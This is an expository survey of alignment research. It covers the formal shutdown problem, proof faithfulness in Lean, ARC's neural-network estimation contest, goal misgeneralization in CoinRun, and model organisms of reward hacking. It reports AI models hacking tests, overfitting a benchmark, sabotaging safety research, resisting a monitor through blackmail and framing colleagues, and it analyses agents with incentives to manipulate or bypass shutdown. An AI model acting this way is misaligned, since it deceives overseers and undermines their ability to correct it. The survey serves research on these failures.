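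| Requirement | Does utility indifference meet it? |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent shuts down if the programmers press the button | Yes |
| 2. It has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it | Not always; it may remove a mechanism that would press the button after good news |
| 3. It has no incentive to press the button or get someone else to | Not always; it may arrange a press after bad news |
| 4. It builds new systems only if they also obey shutdown commands | No; it will give up nothing to ensure this |
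| 5. Otherwise, it maximizes U_N | Yes, but it acts as though nobody will press the button |

Indifference is worth trying because simpler combinations fail at once. Suppose the agent gets a fixed amount of utility for shutting down after the programmers press its shutdown button. If the amount is too low, the agent will give up some utility to stop them from pressing it. If the amount is too high, the agent will try to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing something harmful to alarm the programmers.

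Utility indifference replaces the fixed amount with one that adjusts to the agent's first action, a₁. After a press, the agent gets U_S plus a correction:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

The correction makes the agent's expected utility the same whether or not the programmers press the button, and equal to what it would expect from U_N without a press. The agent will therefore not give up any utility, as measured by U_N, just to make a press more or less likely.

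The same correction causes the failure on requirement 4. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery. It expects 100 units of U_N if it makes the machines obey the shutdown button, and 101 if it saves some effort by omitting this safeguard. U_S is 0 if everything stops after the button is pressed, but minus a million if the machines keep running. The correction offsets this entire loss, so the agent's expected utility is 101 without the safeguard and 100 with it. The agent therefore omits the safeguard, and would do so however small the saving or large the damage.

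The failures on requirements 2 and 3 are less obvious. Suppose the agent gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. Then no press means the coin landed heads, so the expected U_N given no press is 10. The correction gives the agent the same 10 after a press, so it builds the arm. By the same reasoning, it would dismantle an arm that pressed the button on heads.

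Soares and colleagues thought that a different treatment of counterfactuals might fix the problem with the coin. They were less hopeful about fixing the machinery, because compensating the agent for utility lost after a press is central to indifference. They also noticed that requirements 4 and 5 are in tension, which raises the question of how much time and effort an agent should spend preserving its shutdown behaviour if it is otherwise supposed to maximize U_N. The informal wording had hidden this question. The proof that exposed it only cites an earlier theorem, so a faster prover would have saved very little of the work.

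### Formal corrigibility in 2025 and 2026

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) turns the difficulty into a general impossibility result. It considers partially observable environments, in which the agent cannot see the full state. One available action shuts the agent down for no further reward. Another lets it permanently replace its rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any it could earn normally. If an agent maximizes the discounted sum of its rewards, no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria in every environment of this kind. The result does not rule out agents that work in some other way, or a reward function that meets the criteria in one particular environment.

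By contrast, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method for modifying a goal so that an AI pursuing it accepts updates to it, and claims the method works for any goal. The paper distinguishes this from the off-switch game, a 2017 result in which an AI accepts shutdown because it is uncertain what a human wants. That result assumes the AI is already trying to give the human what they want, and building such an AI is a hard open problem. An impossibility result and a method for any goal can both be correct only if their definitions or assumptions differ, so a reader has to compare those before checking the proofs.

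The list of requirements is changing too. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the button with shutdown requests in general, limits the problem to specified circumstances, and drops the requirement that an agent not bring about its own shutdown. It may be good for an agent to encourage people to switch it off if its actions would lead to a catastrophe.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes making shutdown the AI's goal. Developers would keep the AI inside two nested boxes, and breaking out of the inner one would let it reach its own shutdown button. The paper states an informal theorem that developers will never create a dangerously capable AI, because a weaker version would already have escaped the inner box and switched itself off.

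The theorem assumes that developers anticipated every dangerous capability when they built the inner box, that capabilities don't jump past the warning level, that the AI pursues shutdown when it gets the chance, and that people don't push ahead after it has shut itself down. Getting an AI to pursue the goal its developers intended is a large part of the alignment problem, so the third assumption takes for granted much of what one would want to prove. Because the paper states all four assumptions openly, people at least know where to look for problems.

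### What a proof assistant certifies

The trial by Jenne and colleagues suggests that AI systems are now useful for step 5. If a model writes its proof in Lean, a small program called Lean's kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and definitions. The kernel does not check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant, a property researchers call faithfulness.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." A faithful Lean version has to add that the set contains at least one point. Without this condition, the statement is false, because an empty set has no point where the function could attain a maximum. Another version reverses the order of "there is" and "for every", which leaves only the claim that for every point y in the set there is a point x where the function is at least as high. This claim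 is trivial, because x can be y. According to *The Faithfulness Gap*, current systems for translating mathematics into Lean accept all three versions.

Someone who tries to prove the version without the extra condition will notice that something is wrong. But the version with the order reversed is easy to prove, and Lean correctly accepts the proof. The same mistake could ruin a conjecture about honesty. "Some training procedure produces honest answers in every environment" would be an important result, but "For every environment, some training procedure produces honest answers" might be true only because a different procedure can hard-code the right answers for each environment.

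*FaithformBench* (2026) points out that a faithful translation of an invalid step should also be invalid. A translator that quietly repairs a mistake hides it from the person who made it. One possible test is to translate some claims known to be true and some known to be false, then see whether Lean can confirm the expected verdicts. But an unfaithful translation can still get the right verdict, and for an open conjecture nobody knows which verdict to expect.

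Even textbooks are not a completely reliable source of statements to formalize. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) collects 227 university-level statements for translation into Lean and flags 18 of them, about 8 per cent, because they are false as written or lost context when the researchers extracted them.

The most detailed measurements come from *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether eight AI models could find the places where a Lean statement departs from the original. Four people with graduate-level expertise in Lean and mathematics spent about eight person-months linking phrases in 460 pairs of statements and marking each link as faithful or not. GPT-6 Astra was best at finding defects, with an F1 score of 47.8 per cent, a measure that combines the share of real defects a model finds with the share of its reports that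 are right. Astra found every defect in 34.3 per cent of the defective items, but in only 4.5 per cent of those with two or more defects, so it must have found the defect in roughly 70 per cent of the items with just one. These figures measure how well models detect errors, not how often formal statements contain them.

Errors that depend on context were especially hard to find. In one example, a textbook says early on that its vector spaces may be real or complex, but the Lean version in an expert-curated benchmark covered only complex ones until other experts corrected it. Feng and colleagues also withheld the surrounding text from 85 items, which made it impossible to tell whether the translations were faithful. Astra detected this in only 28.2 per cent of them and usually gave a definite verdict on the rest.

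A reader can look up the context missing from these 85 items. Alignment terms such as "option" or "shut down" often have no agreed definition, so the people stating the conjecture have to supply one. They can then test it by writing down small facts that ought to follow and having an AI system prove them in Lean. A definition of optimality should give the 3/4 in the hallway example, and a definition of honesty should classify a model that knowingly repeats its labellers' mistakes as dishonest. If Lean accepts a proof that one of these facts is false, the definition is wrong, and learning this before anyone tries to prove the conjecture saves a lot of work.

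## From latent knowledge to a scored estimation contest at the Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has restated one alignment problem several times, and answers to the later versions are much easier to check than answers to the first. The first version, from 2021, was eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report the information it has even where people cannot check it. By the summer of 2026, ARC was offering cash prizes for estimating the average output of random neural networks.

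The idea of a reason for a model's answers connects the two. A truthful model and one that predicts labels may give the same answers but reach them in different ways. If researchers could find the reason a model answers well in training, they could watch for later answers produced in some other way. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. Michael Winer, in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, thinks it would cure deceptive alignment if it worked, but says ARC has mostly put it aside while studying why models do well in training at all.

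### Heuristic estimates and coincidences

A proof would be the best kind of reason, but nobody expects to prove much about a large network. ARC therefore turned to heuristic estimation, which relies on plausible but unproven assumptions. The standard assumption, called the presumption of independence, is that two events are unrelated until someone finds a connection.

Some pairs of primes, such as 11 and 13, differ by two. Around a million, roughly one number in 14 is prime, so if x and x + 2 were independent, both would be prime for about one x in 190. They aren't quite independent, because x + 2 is odd whenever x is. Correcting for this and for other small divisors raises the estimate by about a third. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many such pairs, though this is still unproved.

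Heuristic estimates can be wrong. According to ARC's no-coincidence principle, whenever something happens that a heuristic estimate makes extremely unlikely, there is a structural reason for it. One of Winer's examples is a reversible circuit, in which every output comes from exactly one input. Even a fairly small random reversible circuit seems to behave like a random reshuffling of its possible inputs. Three wires allow eight inputs, which can be reshuffled in 40,320 ways, so about one random circuit in 40,320 should return every input unchanged. With five wires, the odds are worse than 1 in 10³⁵. Anyone who found a five-wire circuit that did this would look for an explanation, perhaps that its second half undoes its first.

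Making this checkable requires defining what counts as a reason. In a computational version, the reason is given as a string of advice that a fast program can check. The conjecture is that some fast program accepts every circuit with a certain property when given suitable advice, and rejects nearly all random circuits whatever the advice. The property must be one that a few test runs cannot rule out. If the property were returning every input unchanged, for example, the conjecture would be trivially true, because the program could ignore the advice, run the circuit on a single input, and accept if the input came back unchanged.

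Suppose instead that a circuit has 3n wires, and the property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly one chance in 1,024 of producing an output that does too. A random circuit should therefore contain about a thousand such cases, and the probability of none is below 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰. Yet someone who tries a hundred inputs and finds no case has learned very little. The computational no-coincidence conjecture then claims that a single checking program exists, with a running time that grows only polynomially with the size of the circuit, such that:

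- for every circuit with the property, some advice of polynomial length makes the program accept;
- for at least 99 per cent of random circuits, no advice does.

The program may wrongly accept some unusual circuits, so the advice can fall short of a proof. This version gives mathematicians and AI systems a definite statement to prove or refute. But it leaves out things an alignment researcher would need, because the conjecture claims that good advice exists without giving a way to find it, and it is about circuits rather than trained networks.

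### The matching sampling principle

ARC still had no way to tell when an estimate was good enough. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) supplied a standard called the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, an estimator that uses a network's weights should be at least as accurate as running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

The comparison with sampling comes from a concern about rare failures. Suppose a developer has a detector that labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not, and wants to train the model until catastrophes are extremely unlikely. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this only by running the model would take around 10¹⁸ runs, but a developer who knows about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately,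 with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

ARC sees two main obstacles to this kind of training. Sampling is too slow when catastrophes are rare, and a model smarter than the detector could fool it. The principle addresses only the first. Most of the difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge lies in the second, because a detector the model can fool is in much the same position as a person who cannot see what the model knows.

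In its first form, the principle says that every network architecture has an estimator, and that every setting of the weights has a short piece of advice describing the network's structure. Given the weights, the advice and a tolerance ε, the estimator has to meet three requirements:

1. It takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is the expected error from averaging 1/ε² random runs.
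3. It is mechanistic.

At ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator competes with 10,000 random runs.

This version has a loophole, because the advice can contain the answer. ARC closes it by splitting the network's input into a context and a remainder. The estimator must predict the average output for a context drawn at random after the advice is fixed. A context of 100 bits has more than 10³⁰ possible values, so short advice cannot list all the answers.

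The third requirement, "mechanistic", is the weak point because ARC has no formal definition of it. Without it, the principle would be trivially true, since random sampling meets the first two requirements by construction. ARC says its researchers have strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic to guide their work. Winer's rule of thumb is never to assume that behaviour you haven't seen looks like behaviour you have.

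He illustrates the rule by asking how often the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. (Repeats count, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three.) Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the goal is to estimate the average score. If someone checks 1,000 random numbers and finds 520 with an even count and 480 with an odd count, the scores add up to 40. The sampled estimate is then 40/1,000, or 0.04, which assumes that the remaining numbers resemble the sample.

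A mechanistic estimate starts from the heuristic assumptions that even and odd are equally common and that the numbers' scores are independent, so the initial estimate is 0. The 1,000 checked numbers change only their own contribution, so the new estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. Here the mechanistic estimate is much closer, since mathematicians have proved that the scores balance out in the long run. The independence assumption is unproved, though Winer says it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis.

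The same caution can lead to an obviously bad mechanistic estimate. If a network always outputs 1 but the only available argument predicts an average of 0, the estimator has to stay very close to 0 even after seeing the network output 1 on a hundred inputs. A sampler would correctly guess 1. ARC expects such a network to have a short explanation, which the advice can supply.

In practice, somebody also has to find the advice, so a further version of the principle requires a program that watches the network being trained and writes the advice in about the time that training takes. Winer favors watching the training over reading the finished weights because most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that an efficient reader learns nothing from the code beyond what running it would show. Reading the weights of a network scrambled this way would be hopeless.

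### Passing statistics through a random network

ARC has made the most progress on multilayer perceptrons with random weights. Each neuron in these networks takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values. In the version ARC uses for its contest, the neuron then replaces a negative result with zero. Training has added no structure to a random network, so the estimator needs no advice.

The method, cumulant propagation, follows summary statistics through the network instead of individual inputs:

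1. Start with independent, normally distributed inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Work out the means, variances and covariances of the weighted sums in the first layer. A neuron that gives two inputs weights of 0.6 and 0.8 has a sum with mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.
3. Work out what replacing negative values with zero does to these statistics. For this neuron, the mean rises to about 0.40 and the variance falls to about 0.34.
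4. Use the results as the input statistics for the next layer, and repeat until the last one.

Covariances matter because the values of neurons that share inputs tend to rise and fall together. But covariances don't fully describe the values, which no longer follow a bell curve once the negative ones are set to zero. Cumulants are a family of statistics that begins with the mean and the variance. The third measures how lopsided a distribution is, including joint lopsidedness across different neurons. Keeping higher cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation. In a layer of 1,024 neurons, the full table of third cumulants has over a billion entries.

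In 2025, ARC had a sketch of a proof and reported that the method was competitive with sampling in experiments. By 2026, it had a paper in which such methods beat sampling on wide networks, but ARC says they break down as networks get deeper. These results concern average accuracy over random weights, and deliberately chosen weights could still make the estimator inaccurate.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

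In May 2026 ARC opened this problem to everyone through a contest run with AIcrowd, a competition platform. Entrants submit a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer. The checker compares these estimates with reference values obtained by running the network a very large number of times. Producing these values for Phase 1 took about 15,000 times as much computation as entrants may use, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026).

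| Round | Neurons per layer × layers | Budget per network (arithmetic operations) | Main prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, from 28 May | 256 × 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | None |
| Phase 1, 18 June to 31 July | 256 × 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | $50,000 |
| Phase 2, until 17 October | 1,024 × 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | $100,000 |

In every round the budget works out at roughly 65,000 runs of the network. The score, for which lower is better, is

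mean squared error × max(0.1, computation used ÷ budget).

An entry with a squared error of 2 × 10⁻⁸ that uses a quarter of the budget therefore scores 5 × 10⁻⁹. A plain sampler gets about the same score whether it uses a fifth of the budget or all of it, because doubling the samples halves the squared error and doubles the share of the budget used. If an entry goes over budget on a network, its prediction for that network counts as zero. To discourage entrants from fitting their programs to the public test networks, AIcrowd bases the final ranking on new ones.

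The best scores earn $40,000 of the prize money in Phase 1 and $80,000 in Phase 2. The rest goes to the best algorithmic contribution, which ARC picks at its discretion. ARC is most interested in mechanistic methods, according to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), and less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants or AI-written code that nobody can decipher. The score measures accuracy and compute, but a person still has to judge whether a method is mechanistic, a word that remains undefined.

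The judgement was needed because the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling, as AIcrowd acknowledges in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). These networks have no constant terms, so doubling an input doubles the output, and entrants only had to average over input directions. Several teams built the same evenly spread set of 66,048 directions. According to jamesrahenry, a security engineer who came 133rd of 311, one participant proved that this set is within 0.023 per cent of the best possible rule in its class.

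Better formulas would probably not have won Phase 1. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) describes a team that replaced its estimator's means and covariances with the true values at every layer. No entrant could have submitted this version, and it would still have placed only about fifth.

AIcrowd then made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Measurements in the forum thread *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE* suggest how much this helps. With matched computation, the median error of an analytic method was 1.04 times that of plain sampling in the Phase 1 shape and 0.12 times in the Phase 2 shape. The change makes sense if the aim is to develop mechanistic methods. But the principle is supposed to hold for every architecture, so success in Phase 2 will be weaker evidence for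 it than success on the original networks would have been.

*Everything we tried*, by the one-person team 504aldo, gives a detailed account of Phase 2. The team ranked tenth of 139 on the public leaderboard on 10 September. Its estimator follows third cumulants and approximates the fourth. It scored 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, while pure sampling scored around 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, more than 200 times worse. ARC's own third-cumulant algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget, so much of the work went into making it more efficient. AIcrowd was still re-evaluating Phase 1 entries on private networks when it opened Phase 2, so all these scores are provisional.

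ARC warned at launch that entrants could cheat the program that counts arithmetic operations, for instance by altering counts held in memory. jamesrahenry reports that one participant found and used an operation whose additions the program did not count, then disclosed it and declared their own score invalid. Two entries far ahead of the rest disappeared from the leaderboard at the end of Phase 1, after other entrants concluded that no legitimate method could explain them. In Phase 2, all computation must go through the counting program.

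### What AI assistants did for the entrants

ARC ran the contest partly to find out what language models could do with a core research problem once solutions could be scored. ARC encouraged entrants to use the models, but was unsure whether it would learn anything general from entries written mostly by AI.

Many entrants delegated most of the work to AI. Claude wrote every line of 504aldo's estimator, the test scripts and the log of findings, while 504aldo chose the directions, ran the experiments and decided what to submit. According to the *Phase 1 write-up* for another entry, Claude also proposed experiments and drafted the documents under human direction. jamesrahenry mentions an entrant who wrote an 82-page report and never opened a code editor during the competition.

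504aldo started from a version of ARC's method that tracks only means and covariances, and improved its contest score about 73-fold. One step roughly halved the error by estimating part of the fourth cumulant from the covariance, using a single number per layer. Nobody knows why this works, though Claude offered an explanation that 504aldo labelled as unvalidated.

Another entrant, 504aldo, then tested the relationship on a different method and found that it almost vanished in the deeper layers. The two entrants had measured different quantities. While working this out, 504aldo discovered that the original post had confused the covariances before negative values are set to zero with those after. The mistake had no effect on the score, and it took another person with an independent implementation to find it.

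The later improvements came almost entirely from reducing computation. Between the last real gain in accuracy and the version that ranked tenth, 504aldo's score halved while the error stayed about the same. Part of this reduction came from a fast way of multiplying matrices. Another entrant copied the published code and improved the score by 3.5 per cent by changing one setting of that multiplication. An AI agent can find many such improvements if it has a score to guide it, but we learn nothing new from them about how networks behave.

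The assistants did less well at finding ideas in the literature and at judging their own work. Four passes through about 25 papers gave 504aldo no usable method, and Claude could only guess how the leading entries worked. A GPT-5.5 agent improved its score by fitting the estimator to the public test networks. The entrant noticed the sudden improvement and had a second model investigate. jamesrahenry describes a team that logged 396 findings, 113 of which corrected earlier conclusions. The team was disciplined in making these corrections, but their number also shows how often plausible findings needed rechecking.

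These reports come from the competitors themselves, and nobody ran a comparison group without AI. They still suggest that ARC gave AI systems a problem on which they can make measurable progress. Whether that progress helps with alignment depends on the parts of the programme that are not yet scored.

### The parts without a score

The contest keeps almost none of the features listed for the honesty problem. A random network has learned nothing, so it has no hidden knowledge to report and no tendency to say what people want to hear. Anyone with enough computing time can also obtain the labels. ARC knows this and treats random networks as a first step. Winer sets out what else the plan needs.

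The next step is to handle trained networks, where the advice would have to describe learned structure. Winer currently guesses that advice should be a kind of compression. For example, a short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm, together with a random seed, determines the whole of the game-playing network AlphaZero, but running that program means repeating the training. The advice might therefore consist of a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. Winer admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. He says good toy examples would be a huge win and continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

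ARC has started with a network whose first layer is random and only the second is trained. Cumulant propagation may fail there because it drops the higher cumulants, which training can make the most important. ARC reported in 2025 that it could put the necessary statistics into the advice but had not finished working out how to combine them efficiently.

Real data raise another problem, because how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice has to be measured and can't be worked out by reasoning about a network. Winer is willing to learn about the world from samples because the world, unlike the model, hasn't been trained to look good to people and perhaps to fool them. In a simple case, the inputs follow a bell curve with an unknown mean. Estimating the mean from samples and then calculating the network's average output mechanistically is more accurate than running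 the same samples through the network. ARC has spent little time on this problem, but Winer thinks it now consists of bounded technical questions.

The plan also needs a mathematical function that scores outputs or states of the world, to serve as the target for alignment. Winer calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. He favours an AI that helps its user stay safe and learn about the world, and that leaves hard questions to the user's future self. The function would have to distinguish making the world good from making the user think it is good, which brings back much of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

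Mechanistic anomaly detection is furthest from a checkable form. The hope is easy to state in English, but Winer says nobody has turned it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. He cannot say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. This idea connected the study of explanations with honest reporting, so ARC could solve every estimation problem it has posed and still not know how to tell the truthful model from its rival.

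### Christiano's bet

Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026 and made a case for this work. He sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and considers ARC's approach the most promising backup. The approach depends on two bets. The first, which he thinks very likely to be right, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that a search like the one that trains a network could also explain it.

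He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Those goals go well beyond the contest and include explaining trained models and handling real data. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. ARC is hiring an automation lead to build tools, get access to models and computing power, and have AI systems do as much of the technical work as possible.

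David Matolcsi wrote about obstacles in ARC's agenda before most of the current programme existed. Winer responds that Matolcsi's discussion does not cover much of what ARC now considers central. This is a fair point about the estimation problems, which are new, but a weaker one about mechanistic anomaly detection, which Winer himself says is no closer to a precise statement.

Christiano describes the programme as a specific and falsifiable bet, and thinks that if it fails there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months. This is more plausible for the second bet than for the first. When a mechanistic estimate fails, a believer in the first bet can always reply that there is a reason nobody has found yet, and Winer argues much the same about the prime factors. A refutation of the circuit conjecture would be harder to explain away. The second bet has a more practical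 test, which is whether ARC can find a trained network whose behaviour it can explain with reasonable effort. The contest cannot provide that test while all its networks are random.

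## Predicting what a toy model will do

Researchers can test an argument that a certain kind of training produces a certain flaw by carrying out that training on a small scale and seeing whether the flaw appears. They don't have to explain the trained network to do this. They first name the mechanism that is supposed to cause the flaw and build the smallest system that contains it. Before running anything, they write down the result they expect and the result that would count against the argument. They also need controls, such as a run without the supposed cause.

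### How a worry about goals became CoinRun

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) discusses how a trained model's objective will differ from the one used to train it if the model is itself an optimizer. Good performance in training doesn't show which of two goals a model has learned, just as it doesn't distinguish the truthful model from the one that predicts labels. The model could competently pursue the wrong goal once circumstances change.

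Nobody can look up a network's goal, so the worry is hard to check in this form. Langosco, Koch and colleagues restated it in terms of behaviour in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new environment still acts capably but earns little reward, apparently because it is pursuing a different goal. An agent that merely gets stuck has a capability problem instead. Goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to produce real skill, and a proxy goal that matches the intended goal in training but not in the new environment.

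*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level, dodges obstacles and earns a reward only for collecting a coin at the far right. The game can generate as many levels as researchers want, and existing algorithms could learn to play it almost perfectly. Because the coin is always at the far right, an agent that tries to go right earns the same reward as one that tries to get the coin.

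Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. If the worry is justified, an agent should run past the coin to the end of the level. An agent that went for the coin would be evidence against the worry, and one that kept dying on the way would show only a lack of skill.

The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. However, an agent can pick up a coin by accident if it is in the way, so the success rate means little without a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. An untrained program that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50 per cent. The difference is plausibly due to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and obstacles.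 In one level the agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin visible behind it.

To test the cause, Langosco and colleagues varied how often they placed the coin randomly during training. Random placement in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour in the test. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

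The agent might also have been heading for the wall next to the coin. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which fits "go right" better than "go to the wall". But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, whether or not there was a coin. This part and the part that chooses actions had learned different proxies, a possibility that people can easily miss when they argue about "the" goal of a system.

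### What CoinRun left open

The CoinRun experiments showed that an agent trained with a correct reward function can still learn an unintended goal. Langosco and colleagues, who describe their experiments as the first empirical demonstrations of this failure, also found it in other games. In one, agents earned rewards for opening chests with keys. After training with twice as many chests as keys, the agents went out of their way to collect every key, even when half the keys were useless.

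Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't show that the agent contains an optimizer. A network with a strong tendency to move right would behave in much the same way. The agent also had no opportunity to deceive anyone about its goal, so the experiment tested only part of the original worry.

Moving some coins works as a remedy because the researchers know which two goals training failed to distinguish. Armstrong and colleagues raised the collection rate to 71.70 per cent with their company's proprietary algorithm, but only after a person chose the correct goal from two candidates. In the honesty problem, researchers lack labels for the questions that matter, so they can't use the equivalent remedy for those questions.

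### A model organism of reward hacking

Researchers now run similar experiments on language models that they train to have a known flaw. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains that these are called "model organisms", after the fruit flies and other easily studied species used in biology. The models can be large, but the researchers know what is wrong with them. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes that researchers often can't know what is wrong when misalignment arises naturally, and that other influences are also hard to control in those cases.

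A recent example concerns reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring to earn reward without doing the task as intended. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to do this on coding tasks could become misaligned much more broadly, for example by sabotaging safety research. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, prevented most of the broader misalignment. The instruction is supposed to account for the hacking, so that the model doesn't generalize from it.

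Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, asked whether developers could inoculate a model before training it on such tasks by changing its beliefs about reward hacking. They used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented articles and papers written as though some claim were true. Earlier tests had suggested that beliefs implanted this way behave much like genuine ones. If so, a model that believed hacking was acceptable should learn to hack without becoming broadly misaligned. If it became misaligned anyway, the implanted belief was probably shallower than those tests had suggested.

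The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model was then trained on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately incorrect. It could pass by cheating, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. Each condition had four or five runs, most of them only 24 training steps long.

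| Condition | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking without the documents | To check that misalignment spreads in this set-up | It does; individual runs score 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Training with the loopholes closed | To separate the effect of hacking from that of training | Less misalignment than after hacking |
| Hacking with an inoculation prompt | To check that something can prevent the spread | Scores close to those of models that never hacked |
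| Documents, then hacking | To test the prediction | More misalignment; runs score 0.37 to 0.55 |
| Documents, then training with the loopholes closed | To separate the effect of the documents from that of hacking | Less misalignment than after documents and hacking |

The score is the average of ten measures, and a higher score is worse. Eight are ratings of conversations in which an AI auditor tries to draw out misbehaviour. The other two are how often the model tries to stop a new monitoring system, using blackmail if necessary, and how often it frames a colleague for a regulatory violation.

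The prediction failed. The documents made the model describe hacking favourably, even when questioners argued with it, but it still became broadly misaligned after learning to hack. It scored worse on all ten measures than models that had learned to hack without the documents. Of the 126 ways to divide the nine runs into groups of five and four, the actual division gives the largest difference in average score. The probability of this by chance is 1/126, or about 0.008, the lowest value this test can give with nine runs.

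One possible explanation was that documents can't influence what a model learns from later training. Jose and Stastny tested this by training a model on about 19,000 documents associating reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that an action's outcomes determine whether it is right. After learning to hack, the model gave many more consequentialist answers, whereas learning to hack without the documents had no meaningful effect on the answers. They conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an existing one. One additional experiment is limited support for that conclusion, and they acknowledge that the distinction simplifies several factors. They also used only one model and one training environment.

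The experiment still shows that asking the model about reward hacking is a bad check, because a developer who did so before the later training would have concluded that the inoculation had worked.

### Flaws put in by hand

A flaw that researchers put into a toy model by hand may not behave like one that emerges during ordinary training. They can also keep adjusting the model until it behaves as they expected. Recent evidence partly supports both objections.

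Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compared models with the same planted behaviour but different training. Two of them showed the behaviour about 71 per cent of the time, but one responded normally to everyday requests while the other repeated itself. They also tested 80 released model organisms that followed a hidden rule, such as when to buy a car. These scored only 46.7 per cent for natural reasoning, where 100 per cent means indistinguishable from the unmodified model. Retraining them on pairs of better and worse answers improved this score significantly.

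Such damage matters because researchers use these organisms to judge tools for finding hidden flaws. The logit lens, one of nine tools in the comparison, is meant to read words from a network's intermediate layers. It improved most at recovering the hidden rule in organisms whose general abilities had improved most. The pattern was similar in 19 organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which planted three harmless quirks using up to seven training recipes. These are correlations, but they suggest that a tool can fail on an organism because of how the organism was trained.

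Wang and colleagues recommend mixing the organism's weights with those of the original model:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × organism's weights.

At q = 1 the organism is unchanged, and at q = 0 the flaw is gone. Values in between preserve more of the original's abilities but may weaken the flaw. The method makes organisms more realistic but gives their builders another setting to adjust.

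The reward-hacking result also varies between models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI's reward-hacking versions of o3-mini and GPT-4o scored 0 per cent on the paper's main test of misalignment. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated Anthropic's experiment on four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). All four learned to hack when their prompts described the hacks, but misalignment didn't rise consistently, and it hardly changed in the largest model.

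When the models learned about the hacks from documents instead, one 7-billion-parameter model framed its colleague in 65 per cent of trials. But a control run with hacking disabled also became more misaligned, so the 65 per cent figure alone makes the overall increase look clearer than it was. Golechha and colleagues tried several changes to make the rates higher and more consistent, but report that these didn't succeed.

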